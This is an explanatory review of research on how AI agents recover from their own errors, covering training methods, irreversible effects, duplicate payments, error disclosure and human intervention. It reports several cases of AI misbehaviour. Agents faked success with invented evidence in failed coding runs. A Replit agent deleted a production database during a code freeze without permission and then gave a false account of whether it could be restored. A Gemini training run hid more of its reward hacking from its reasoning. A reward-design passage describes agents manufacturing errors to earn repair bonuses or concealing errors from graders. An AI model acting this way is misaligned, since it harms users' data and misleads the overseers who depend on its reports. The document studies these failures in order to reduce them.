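About half of the improvement in PALADIN came from help that the agent received while working. Vuddanti and colleagues trained models on more than 50,000 runs with inserted tool faults and written repairs. They also gave the agent a bank of about 55 typical faults, each with a recommended response, and the agent looked up the most similar fault when a tool failed.

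Gemma-3-12B recovered in 32.8% of cases after training on successful runs, 61.4% after recovery training, and 89.7% with both recovery training and the bank. For Llama-3.1-8B, recovery training without the bank gave 48.6%, slightly below the 49.2% from training on successful runs, so the entire advantage came from the bank. GPT-5 simulated the tools, wrote the repairs and graded the results, so these scores may partly measure how well the models learned GPT-5's preferred responses. The bank is also less likely to help with an agent's own errors, which often produce no error message to look up.

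Surgical teams also benefit from help at the moment something goes wrong. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest or severe bleeding. Each team used checklists in half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest. Teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with the checklists and 23% without them. These were trained professionals, so the checklists mostly helped them use what they knew.

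Some agents may already be able to recover from errors but not do so unprompted. Bang and colleagues saw large gains when they told desktop agents to go back, and conclude that the ability to recover is latent. That would help explain why fairly modest training can change behaviour, since it may mainly teach agents when to use skills they already have. But an agent working alone would have to notice the error before it could use those skills.

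### Does ordinary reinforcement learning already teach recovery?

In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The model often meets its own errors as it practises, so the objection to flawless examples doesn't apply. *S²R* (2025), which describes a method for reasoning models, cites earlier work by Kumar and colleagues as evidence that models typically fail to learn valid self-correction from examples and that reinforcement learning can improve it.

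ReRail shows that agents can learn at least some recovery from examples. Agents can look at a screen or run a command to find out what went wrong.

Two studies of ordinary reinforcement learning reach nearly opposite conclusions. Li and Cai, described earlier, found that rewarding a small model for completing tasks reduced its errors but left its recovery rate largely unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that reinforcement learning improved recovery but not ordinary steps.

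Zhu and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B before and after such training by sampling 16 actions from each version in identical situations. They scored moves in FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, by their exact value. In a coding task, they scored each step by running its code against a set of tests. The trained version chose better in only 42.8% of FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of coding ones. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just beforehand, those figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. After an error, the trained version also finished FrozenLake 51.3% of the time and the coding task 38.5% of the time, compared with 38.6% and 22.9% for the untrained version.

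The difference in method may explain the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues inserted the errors, and both of their tasks show the effects of an action almost at once. Li and Cai counted how many of the model's own faulty steps it repaired, and the model had to notice those steps first. If so, ordinary reinforcement learning teaches agents to respond to visible errors, but agents need more targeted practice with errors they have to discover themselves. Nobody has yet tested this by applying both measures to the same trained model.

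*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) describes one form of targeted practice. When a tool call fails during training, a separate model explains the error, and the agent makes several new attempts from that point. The method always uses the agent's latest errors, like DAgger and unlike a fixed collection such as ReRail's, so the practice stays relevant as the agent changes. On a test of multi-turn tool use, it raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate by 5.7 percentage points and its overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%.

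### Could rewarding repair encourage errors?

A developer who wants better recovery might pay the agent a bonus for each repair, but this can make errors profitable. Suppose finishing a task earns a reward of 1, a repair earns a bonus B on top, and the agent has a chance s of repairing an error and finishing. If it could have finished without any error, making one on purpose pays when:

s(1 + B) > 1, or B > (1 − s) ÷ s

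An agent that recovers from half its errors would earn more by creating them only if the bonus exceeded 1. At a recovery rate of 80%, the threshold is 0.25, and at 95% it is about 0.05, so it falls as the agent gets better at repair. Training reinforces whatever earns more, so the agent could learn to create errors without any intention to cheat.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a similar failure with rewards for good habits. The model collected more and more of these rewards while its accuracy fell. The guide recommends giving them only when the final answer is correct. That would stop an agent from getting a bonus for a fake repair that leaves the task unfinished, but it wouldn't stop the agent from creating an error and then really fixing it, because the agent in the calculation above already gets the bonus only when it finishes the task.

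Even without a bonus, an agent that can easily repair its errors may learn to take less care. If carelessness causes an error in a fifth of tasks and the agent can't repair any of them, taking care is worth 0.2 of a reward per task. If it repairs 90% of them, taking care is worth only 0.02, and a small saving in time may outweigh that. Taking less care is reasonable when errors have little consequence, but it is a problem when they do harm before they are repaired and the reward doesn't count that harm.

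Some evidence suggests that this happens. While Zhu and colleagues trained their model on the coding task, its reward for whole runs rose by 0.331, but the average quality of its individual steps fell by 0.097. The agent had enough turns to fix a poor step, so avoiding one added little to its reward. The fall in step quality may also be harmless, since submitting a rough draft and reading the test results is a sensible way to write code, even though the draft scores badly. That can't explain the result on FrozenLake, where the researchers knew the exact value of each move and the trained model still chose moves no better than the original did. When only a few turns were allowed, the trained model's advantage shrank on all the tasks and sometimes reversed.

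A related pattern appears in question answering. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) reports that training only for a correct final answer increasingly led a model to abandon correct answers and then return to them, which earned the same reward as keeping them throughout.

The results from ReRail and from Bu and colleagues don't show whether recovery training made their models less careful. The models completed more tasks after training, but a model can do that while making more errors, as long as it repairs enough of them. Neither study reports errors per run before and after training.

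The simplest way for developers to reduce the risk is to start practice from existing errors, so that the agent gets no reward for making them. ReRail does this, and so does *ScRPO* (2025), which stores a model's wrong answers and later rewards only the correction.

Another option is to keep giving full reward for a correct first answer. Abbasloo and Cheng train a model to answer, argue against its answer, and then decide whether to change it. By their published formula, a model that is right both times and judges the counterargument correctly earns a reward of 2.4. One that starts out wrong and accepts a correct counterargument earns 1.4. If the first answer and the counterargument are both wrong but the final answer is right, the model also earns 2.4, so a wrong first answer can at best earn as much as a correct one.

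Scoring each step would be better still, but few tasks allow it. In FrozenLake, exact scores for each move largely removed the agent's weakness when it had few turns. On a tool-use test without such scores, similar methods did no better than ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues therefore varied the number of turns available during training, so that the agent couldn't always count on having enough left to fix its mistakes. This improved results across different turn limits, and the quality of individual steps declined less.

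One of the scores used by Vuddanti and Chittiprolu penalizes the agent for each repair step. Such a penalty is riskier as a training reward, because the agent can also avoid it by leaving errors uncorrected. Penalizing the error itself is safer, provided the error count doesn't rely on the agent's own reports, which would teach the agent not to report errors.

Research on people provides limited evidence that practice with errors need not make learners careless. In error management training, trainees explore a task with little guidance, and instructors tell them to expect errors and learn from them. *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants and found that these trainees did better than those whose training discouraged or avoided errors, by 0.44 standard deviations on average. The advantage was 0.80 on tasks that differed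 from the training and only 0.20 on similar ones. Most of the benefit appeared after training, when the trainees had to perform well. However, the trainees were not rewarded for each error they fixed, so the studies are weak evidence about an agent whose reward depends on having something to fix.

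## Which errors can be undone, and what must the surrounding software provide?

Whether an agent can undo an error depends on its environment as well as its skill. It can restore a deleted file only if a copy exists. It can avoid charging a customer twice only if the payment service lets it look up the first charge or ignores the second request. Training the agent provides neither the copy nor these payment features. In the one test of whether errors stayed fixable, many did until the end of the run, but others became permanent as soon as the agent acted.

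### Reversible, compensatable and irreversible effects

Sah and colleagues sort the effects of an agent's actions into three classes:

- *Reversible*: the agent can restore the earlier state, for example by deleting a release tag it added to a code repository.
- *Compensatable*: a second action can offset the effect, though the first action still happened. A refund offsets a payment, but the customer was still charged.
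- *Irreversible*: no later action can offset the effect, as when an alert wakes the engineer on call.

In the chat run, renaming the account was reversible, but the message to Mike Chen was at best compensatable, by a line of explanation. An error's class depends partly on the software. If an email program holds each message for 30 seconds before sending it, a message to the wrong person is reversible during that time.

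A reversible error may still be hard for an agent to reverse. In *SecondChance*, six of the AppWorld errors were deleted records that the researchers had shown how to restore. Ten models tried to fix each of these errors with a repair plan, but they restored the record in only two of the 60 runs. Across the whole test, 57 errors had a known fix, including 12 that no model ever corrected. Those 12 were failures of skill. The researchers proved that another 15 errors could not be repaired exactly by any agent, however skilled.

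### A payment that goes through twice

In the subscription renewal from UndoBench, the service charges the card but its reply is lost, so the agent's software resends the request and the customer pays twice. Plain retry, which automatically resends failed calls, left a duplicate effect like this in 53.33% of 960 attempts with the two small Llama models.

The standard remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that the sender attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same label, the server returns the first result without acting again. Attaching keys to every request reduced duplicates only to 45.42%, because only three of the 12 services supported them. Duplicates disappeared on those three, including for subscription renewals, which had gone through twice in 60% of attempts under plain retry. Three other services already blocked or absorbed repeats, and the other six accounted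 for all 436 remaining duplicates. In the later test with Gemini and GLM, where every service supported keys, there were no duplicates.

A log on the agent's side was a poor substitute because it recorded what the agent had sent but not what the service had done. Duplicates stayed at 51.67%.

### When checking first is enough

The 53.33% figure mostly reflects the retry rule. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) let the models decide whether to resend a request, and told them that every action must happen exactly once. The tests used six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. When an action succeeded but the reply was lost, six leading models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the action in just 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked whether it had taken effect before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%.

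Checking first does not help with every fault. The table shows how often four models, including Opus 5.5 and one weaker model, duplicated an action. In the ordinary version of the test, only billing and one social media platform accepted keys.

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Duplicates, ordinary services | Duplicates, keys accepted everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took effect, reply lost | Timeout | 9% | 4% |
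| Took effect, server reported an error | Error | 21% | 6% |
| Half of a batch took effect | Timeout | 25% | 0% |
| Took effect 90 seconds later | Timeout | 61% | 9% |
| Network delivered it twice | Success | 74% | 7% |

In the first three rows, where an immediate check can reveal what happened, the choice of model mattered most, accounting for 53% of the variation in duplicates that Li's analysis could explain. In the last two rows, the choice of model accounted for only 8%, while the rules of the service, such as whether the service accepted keys, accounted for 81%. An agent whose request the network delivers twice sees an ordinary success message and has no reason to check.

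Li proves that when requests can be delayed, checking alone cannot guarantee that a payment is made exactly once. Suppose a payment request times out and the agent finds no charge on the account. Either the request was lost or it is still on its way, and until it arrives, every check gives the same result in both cases. An agent that always completes the payment after a lost request must eventually resend it, so it will also resend when the original is only late. If the agent always finishes within time T, and a new charge takes time λ to appear on the account, any delay longer than T + λ is certain to cause a duplicate.

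An agent can avoid this by leaving the payment unfinished, or by waiting if it knows the longest possible delay. When every delay was 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour got only 84% right, and the average run took 50 minutes. With keys accepted everywhere, agents got 92% right in about a minute.

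When keys were available, the remaining failures came from how agents used them. In the 432 cases where an agent resent a delayed request with its original key, no duplicate resulted. The duplicates came from 56 cases where the first request had no key and two where the agent made up a new key for the second request. Li suggests that the scaffold attach one key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies.

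Some common software features make recovery less reliable. Automatic retries that the agent never sees cut the share of fully correct runs from 72% to 50%. A listing that updates slowly can also do more harm than no listing. Leading models duplicated 31% of faulty actions on services with slow listings, but 13% on services where they could not check. The rate was lower when they could not check because they usually asked a simulated operator who could see what had happened.

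### Before, during or after the change

Sah and colleagues also tried a rule that checks whether a request has already taken effect before resending it, on the four workflows with several linked changes. When the request had failed before taking effect, recovery was about 77% with either this rule or plain retry. When only the confirmation was lost, the rule raised recovery from 43% to 75%, and when the fault occurred partway through the changes, it raised recovery from zero to 26%.

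The agent recovered from a half-finished change only in the workflow that moved a web service to a new version. The check showed that the new version was already running, so the agent skipped that step and switched the traffic over. In the code repository, a leftover lock file blocked every further command. In the storage workflow, the check missed the half-finished upload, so the software uploaded the file again. In the database, a table existed only in part and did not match the catalogue. Sah and colleagues conclude that seeing the state is not enough if no permitted action can repair it.

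The rule's results after a lost confirmation also overstate how well it works. In the main set of workflows, seven services offered no way to check whether a request had taken effect, and the rule scored 100% on them by not resending. This was correct only because every request in that test had taken effect. If a payment request had been lost on the way, not resending it would have left the payment unmade.

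### When does an error become permanent?

*SecondChance* traced, state by state, when errors became permanent in 30 runs from BFCL, the set of scripted requests. It counted an error as permanent from a given action only after carrying out a working fix from the state just before that action and proving from the environment's code that no fix existed just after it. Nine errors met this standard, and in all nine the wrong action itself made a fix impossible. Another 14 could still be fixed after the agent's last action. *SecondChance* could not classify the other seven.

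For the 14, the agent had the rest of its run to make the repair. This adds to the doubt that lock-in during coding runs marks the point where repair becomes impossible, though the tasks were different.

The nine permanent errors need prevention, as *SecondChance* concludes, because even an agent that noticed its mistake at the next step would be too late to undo it. But the test counts only exact repairs, so the nine include the share order, a compensatable error that the agent could cancel but not erase. The split between nine and 14 also depends on the test's tools. In BFCL, the stored data changes only when the agent acts. In ordinary work, a recipient may read the message or the market may fill the order, so an error can become permanent while the agent does nothing.

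Software can sometimes prevent a permanent error by delaying the action. Wang and colleagues describe a system called Cordon, which holds an agent's outgoing actions in an outbox and releases them only after checking them together. Until then, the agent can correct a mistake by editing the outbox. Holding actions slows the agent, and it does not work when the agent needs the result of one action to choose the next. For those actions, the software can limit what the agent is allowed to do or have a person approve it first.

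Agents can also undo their own repairs. In the BFCL runs of *SecondChance*, models given a repair plan corrected the error in 84 runs but later reversed the correction in 13 of them. A check at the end of the run would catch these reversals.

### Restoring a saved state

Many scaffolds periodically save the agent's state so they can restore it after a failure. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop. Restoring the agent in those runs would have left the faulty instructions in place or given it no reason to choose a better plan, though it might have chosen one by luck.

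These numbers are an AI annotator's judgments; nobody reran the agents with a restore. They probably also overstate how well restoring would work, because 92 of the 95 runs changed nothing outside the agents' own workspace. Something also has to trigger the restore. When the annotator listed the safeguards that would have both detected the error and been able to act on it, it included saved states for only one run.

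Restoring an agent after it has changed outside systems can create new errors. The agent loses its record of a payment, but the payment remains. Keys may not prevent a second payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that a restored agent writes a slightly different request, which the server treats as new. In UndoBench, the software computed each key from the task and the exact contents of the call, so a reworded payment note would produce a different key. This method would also treat two identical payments as one, even if the user wanted both.

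A safer design gives each action a key before the agent sends the request, and stores the key and the result where a restore cannot erase them. After a restore, the software can return the recorded result without sending the request again. Such designs are still rare. *Always-On Agents* covers 435 works, of which only 27 provide any way to roll back.

In 2002, David Patterson and colleagues at Berkeley and Stanford proposed *recovery-oriented computing*, which accepts that faults and operator mistakes will happen and designs systems to cope with them. Their undo had three steps: rewind the system to before the mistake, repair the cause, and replay the work that users had done since. Simply restoring an agent to an earlier state leaves the cause of its mistake unrepaired.

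### Fast repair, and repair after harm

Patterson and colleagues also argued that designers should put more effort into fast repair, based on the formula for how much of the time a system is working:

availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + time to repair)

A system that fails every 1,000 hours and takes ten hours to repair is available 99.0% of the time. Cutting the repair time to one hour raises availability to 99.9%, the same improvement as making failures ten times rarer. This reasoning also applies to an agent that takes a website offline. But availability measures only lost time, so it leaves out most of the harm from a duplicate payment or a leaked file.

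*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what people want from an agent once it has done harm. In one example, an agent installs a software update that turns out to be malicious. It could disconnect the machine, remove the update, restore a backup, or wipe the disk and change every password. When people compared 1,130 pairs of repair plans for such situations, they tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted repairs, even at the expense of thoroughness or preventing a recurrence. But two people judging the same pair agreed only slightly more often than chance (a score of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so an agent would often need to ask its own user.

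The researchers then trained a small model on these judgments and had it choose among ten plans for each of 50 desktop tasks that began after the harm. They estimate that 67% of the time, people would prefer the resulting repairs to those Claude Sonnet 4.5 made alone. This figure compares the two sets of repairs but doesn't measure how often either removed the harm. The researchers also told the agent that something had gone wrong, which agents often fail to notice themselves.

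In one task, an agent had posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public company channel. It deleted the message, confirmed that only the accounting team still had access, posted the file in the right channel, and explained the mistake to the people concerned. The agent could have done little more, but anyone who had already opened the file would still know what was in it.

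## Do agents admit their errors?

Most agents that researchers have tested rarely tell the user about an error unless prompted. Without a repair plan, only one of the 12 models that continued from real errors in *SecondChance* regularly told the customer what had gone wrong. In failed coding runs, agents backed up false claims of success with invented evidence about a quarter of the time.

Telling the user about an error is part of recovery because the user can often do things that the agent can't. If an agent pays the wrong person and promptly says so, the user may be able to ring the bank while the payment is still pending.

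A silent repair does less immediate harm, but it hides how often the agent makes errors, because the user sees only the ones left unrepaired. An agent that makes four errors per run and silently repairs three looks the same as one that makes a single error and doesn't repair it. If the user then moves both agents to work that can't be undone, such as sending out press releases, the first will do four times as much damage, and the user couldn't have predicted this from its record.

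A reasonable rule is for agents to report any error that changed something outside their own working files, even if they have since fixed it, because someone may have acted on the change before the fix. Agents shouldn't report every slip, since a user who gets a message about each mistyped command will soon stop reading the messages.

### Which models told the customer?

*SecondChance* reports how often agents admitted errors on 18 saved states from phone-company tasks, each with a known fix. An AI judge read the agent's messages to the customer and counted an admission only if it could quote a message saying that the earlier action was wrong or needed undoing. The table covers the six models with the highest admission rates when given a repair plan. The first results column combines runs in which the agent got no help, was told there was an error, or was told where the error was. The counts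 are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Told the customer, no plan (of 54 runs) | Told the customer, with plan (of 18) | Corrected the error, with plan (of 18) | Complete recovery, with plan (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 40 | 16 | 16 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
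| gpt-oss-20b | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Without a plan, GPT-6.1-Sol told the customer about its error in 74% of its runs, and no other model did so in more than 6%. In two thirds of these runs, the model had just read a note that one of its earlier actions was a mistake and still did not tell the customer.

The 74% includes the runs with a note, so it doesn't measure how often agents admit errors unprompted. With no help, GPT-6.1-Sol must have admitted its error to the customer in at least eight of its 18 runs (44%), because it recovered completely in eight and a complete recovery required an admission.

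The other models may have failed to report their errors partly because nobody had asked them to. The companies' policies in the test don't require it, and *SecondChance* added the requirement itself. The repair plan did tell agents to explain the error, and five models that had almost never done so then did in 61% to 67% of runs. But the plan also described the error and how to fix it, so it isn't clear how much a simple instruction to report mistakes would achieve, though this would be easy to test.

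With a plan, those five models admitted the error in 59 runs and corrected it in 26, so in at least 33 runs the customer heard about an error that was still there at the end. gpt-oss-20b admitted the error 11 times and never fixed it. An admission without a fix still helps, because the customer can ask for a member of staff, but it leaves the customer to arrange the repair.

Some models kept changing the same account without ever fixing the error, for example by buying data for the phone line where they had wrongly turned on roaming. gpt-oss-20b did this in 26% of its runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 25%. The researchers did not judge whether each further change was also an error.

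Silent repairs, by contrast, were rare. The judge reviewed 279 of the test's customer-service runs in which the agent had fixed the error, and in at least 256 of them the agent had told the customer. Most of these runs had a plan, and nearly all the others came from GPT-6.1-Sol, so the result is little evidence of how other models behave when they fix an error unprompted.

Nobody has checked the count of admissions against human readers' judgments, and it seems to miss some. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made two complete recoveries with a plan, both of which required telling the customer, but the count includes only one admission from it. A few missed admissions could not explain the gap between 74% and 6%.

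### Fix first or ask first?

An agent that finds its own error can fix it and then tell the user, or explain the problem and ask before changing anything. *SecondChance* accepts either, because the repair only restores the customer's own settings and asking takes an extra turn.

When GPT-6.1-Sol knew the location of the error but had no plan, it usually fixed the error before telling the customer. It did so in nine of its 11 complete recoveries, and in ten of the 11 it never asked for permission. When it had a plan that included an instruction to ask first, it asked in all 13 of its complete recoveries. These took a median of 15 calls to the model, compared with 11 without a plan. The difference is only a rough estimate of how many calls asking added, because the model also recovered from more errors with a plan, and some of those may have needed more work.

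The researchers also applied a stricter score, which counts a recovery only if the agent explained the error and got the customer's explicit agreement before fixing it. They used three runs from each of the 18 states. GPT-6.1-Sol met the stricter standard in 9 of its 20 complete recoveries without help, 7 of 27 with a notice, 2 of 32 with the location, and 43 of 44 with a plan. Without an instruction to ask, the model asked less often the more it was told about the error. It may have been less sure of errors it found itself, and so checked with the customer. That would be sensible, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

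Every state in the test contained a real error, so asking could never save a customer from a mistaken repair. The test therefore measures the downside of asking but not its main benefit. Four extra calls seem worthwhile when the repair is hard to reverse, such as cancelling an order for something that may sell out. When the agent is only switching a setting back, telling the user afterwards is probably enough.

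### Invented success

Agents can also report that a failed task has succeeded. Zhao and colleagues found *fabricated success*, in which an agent claims a result and supports it with fake evidence, in 26% (about 308) of their 1,184 failed coding runs. In 41% of the runs with fabricated success, the agent also did other unproductive things, such as repeating an approach that had already failed.

Anyone who relied on these agents' own reports would often have been misled. If all 610 successful runs and all 308 runs with fabrication ended with a report of success, a third of those reports were false. Any failed runs in which the agent mistakenly reported success, without fabricating anything, would raise that share. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

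Zhao and colleagues describe fabrication as a response to failure, not a cause of it, because it usually starts once the run is already lost. In 84% of cases, the fabrication began at or after lock-in, the step after which the annotators saw no successful repair. The median case began exactly at that step.

The labels can't fully support this conclusion, because the annotators placed lock-in with hindsight. Suppose an agent's tests fail at step 12, and it writes a fake results file instead of fixing the code. No repair follows, so the annotators would put lock-in at about step 12 even if the code was easy to fix. The labels therefore wouldn't distinguish a run that was already lost from one that the agent abandoned by faking the result. The annotators agreed closely on the steps (a score of at least 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that shows only that they applied the definition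 consistently.

Some of the 84% would arise even without a causal link, because more than half of the steps in the typical failed run came after lock-in, and agents tend to claim success near the end.

Fabrication was rarely the first thing to go wrong. Lock-in can't come before the decisive error, so at most 16% of fabrication began before that error. To test whether fabrication also prevents agents from finishing tasks they could have completed, researchers could restore each run to the step just before the fabrication and have the agent continue under instructions to report any failing test. If agents then often completed the task, some of these runs were still recoverable at lock-in.

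### The Replit database

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit admitted a serious error when questioned but was wrong about whether it could be undone. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using the agent to build an app. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he was delighted with it until 18 July, when he complained that it had been hiding bugs with fake data and fake reports and lying about a test.

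The agent then deleted Lemkin's live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the agent deleted it during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin pressed the agent, it admitted that it had run database commands without permission and destroyed all the production data. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* quotes the agent's explanation that it had run `npm run db:push` because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. The model wrote that explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent ran the command.

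When Lemkin then asked about getting the data back, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July, he wrote that Replit "was wrong, and the rollback did work". Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually, while heise online reports that he could import a backup. heise online adds that the app was only a demo, though it held real data, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

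The agent could have found the right answer in Replit's documentation, which said that a rollback includes database changes, according to The Stack. TechSpot's *Vibe coding dream turns to nightmare as Replit deletes developer's database* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and confirmed that the company had backups and a one-click restore function.

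Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Masad confirmed the deletion. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding a database he could have restored. He told Fortune that he now knows to challenge such statements. Under the rules of *SecondChance*, the agent would get credit for admitting the error, but its false claim about the rollback would rule out a complete recovery.

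Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and working on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything. These measures make a deletion less likely and easier to undo. They don't make the agent's account of its errors more accurate, so the software should also show the user directly which backups exist and how to restore them.

### Can training teach models to hide mistakes?

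Training can make a model less open about what it does, even when developers intend to improve its behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for *reward hacking* to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning credit without doing the task as intended, for example by editing a test so that it passes.

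According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. But signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of its hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages measure different things. If the features give a fair count of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start (89 open and 11 silent), there were 126 at the end (80 open and 46 silent). Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while open ones fell by about a tenth. The 61% fall therefore seems to reflect how much the model wrote about hacking more than how many hacks it mentioned.

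In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the fall, though Google compared only two runs, and the penalised run was small and not part of any product. Dragan and Popa cite the result to show why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

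A model's reasoning is not a message to the user, and a deliberate shortcut differs from an honest error. But the same incentive arises whenever a model loses reward for what it reveals. Suppose training deducts 1 point for an error that the agent reports and D points for an unreported error that the grader finds. If the grader finds unreported errors with probability d, honesty pays only when:

d × D > 1

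If hiding an error saves an agent one point, a grader that finds one unreported error in ten would have to deduct more than 10 points for each one it finds to make reporting the better choice. Even then, the agent would benefit from hiding the kinds of error that the grader is especially bad at finding.

Developers can avoid this by not penalizing the agent for what it reports. In a method described in December 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a *confession*, a separate account of where it had failed to follow its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and its contents did not affect the reward for the answer. When the model had misbehaved in its answer, it often confessed, and training made its confessions modestly more honest.

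However, a model can only confess to errors it has noticed. The desktop agents in *CUA-Recovery* missed most of the errors that ruined their runs, and an agent that believes it finished the job will honestly report that it did. Confessions are therefore more promising for detecting fabricated success, where the agent produced the fake evidence itself, than for detecting mistakes like building a website in the wrong folder. They would also have added little in the Replit case, where the agent admitted the deletion when asked and was wrong about the backup.

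## When should a person step in?

A person should step in when leaving an agent to repair its own error would be worse, on average, than interrupting it. That depends mainly on how likely the agent is to repair the error soon and how much damage the error does in the meantime.

The person overseeing the agent can wait, help by sending a hint and letting the agent continue, stop the agent, or take over and fix the error by hand. Stopping the agent limits the damage only if the agent's actions are causing it. Stopping an agent that is making duplicate payments would prevent more of them, but stopping the chat agent that had renamed its account "Alex Turner" would have left the false name in the company directory.

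### Comparing the costs

Suppose an agent has put the wrong price on a product in an online shop. A person can correct the price immediately, at a cost of $10 in working time. Alternatively, the person can wait, check again after five steps, and correct the price then if the agent hasn't. Let s be the chance that the agent repairs the error within those five steps, and D the damage for each step that the price stays wrong. If the agent's own repair takes two steps when it happens:

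cost of waiting = s × 2D + (1 − s) × (5D + $10)

| Damage per step | Step in now | Wait, 80% chance of self-repair | Wait, 30% chance of self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $10 | $3.30 | $9.05 |
| $2 | $10 | $7.20 | $15.20 |
| $4 | $10 | $12.40 | $23.40 |

Waiting is cheaper in both cases at 50 cents per step, and stepping in is cheaper in both at $4. At $2, waiting is cheaper if the chance of self-repair, s, is 80%, but stepping in is cheaper if it is 30%. The break-even point is D = 10s ÷ (5 − 3s), or about $3.08 per step when s is 80% and 73 cents when it is 30%.

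D, the damage per step, should include the risk of permanent harm. A 1% chance per step of permanently losing $1,000 adds $10 to D, so the person should step in immediately in either case.

Waiting also gives the person more evidence. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies when a small model should hand its work to a stronger one. Waiting can be worthwhile because the model can still hand over its work if new evidence lowers the estimated chance of success, even though new evidence doesn't change that estimate on average.

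### Will the agent repair the error itself?

Agents that repair their errors usually do so quickly. In ReInBench, Duan and colleagues found that half of the repairs on desktop tasks took two steps or fewer, and half of those on web tasks took three or fewer. A few took much longer, up to 78 steps on the desktop and 48 on the web. If a person waits a few steps before stepping in, agents therefore have time to make many of these repairs, but they never repaired about 45% of the desktop errors and two thirds of the web errors.

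Duan and colleagues built ReCoF, a program that predicts whether an agent will repair an error it has just made. ReCoF takes as input the task's goal and up to five recent steps, ending with the error. One part of it was trained on the text and screenshots of past errors to recognize which ones agents tend to repair. In the other part, the model GLM-5.3-Flash estimates how hard the current error would be for this agent to repair. ReCoF combines the two predictions, and GLM's estimate affects how much weight each one gets.

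The predictions were scored by Macro-F1, which gives repaired and unrepaired errors equal weight, so a program can't score well by always predicting the more common outcome. ReCoF scored 73.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 73.0% for Kimi K2.5, while simply asking GLM for a prediction scored 68.8% and 61.7%. ReCoF added little for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it scored 74.2% and simply asking GLM scored 72.9%.

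These predictions are accurate enough to affect some decisions. According to the published figures, the Claude 3.7 agent repaired about 30% of the errors that ReCoF predicted it would leave and about 80% of the others. These are the two chances in the table. If all the repairs were quick, ReCoF's prediction would change the decision in the shop example whenever the damage was between 73 cents and $3.08 per step. Outside that range, the person should make the same choice whatever ReCoF predicts.

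Duan and colleagues did not test any interventions, so their results don't show that acting on ReCoF's predictions would help. Annotators had also located each error in hindsight. Live use would require detecting the error first, which is often the harder problem.

### Help can do harm

Accurately predicting that an agent will fail does not guarantee that intervening will help. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict from a partial run whether an agent would fail. It scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of research questions, these interventions reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38.5% at best, while GLM-4.7's changed by less than four percentage points.

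Help can rescue runs that would have failed, but it can also spoil runs that would have succeeded. Let f be the share of runs that fail without help, g the share of those that help rescues, and h the share of successful runs that it spoils:

change in success rate = f × g − (1 − f) × h

Help raises an agent's success rate only when f > h ÷ (g + h), where f is the share of runs that fail without help, g is the share of those failing runs that help rescues, and h is the share of successful runs that it spoils. In a pilot on 50 simulated household tasks, help rescued about 12% of Qwen-3-8B's failing runs and spoiled about 56% of its successful ones, so it would raise the success rate only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed about 89% of the time, and in the full test the most clearly beneficial form of help raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points. The 56%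 is a rough estimate, because the agent completed only about one pilot task in ten.

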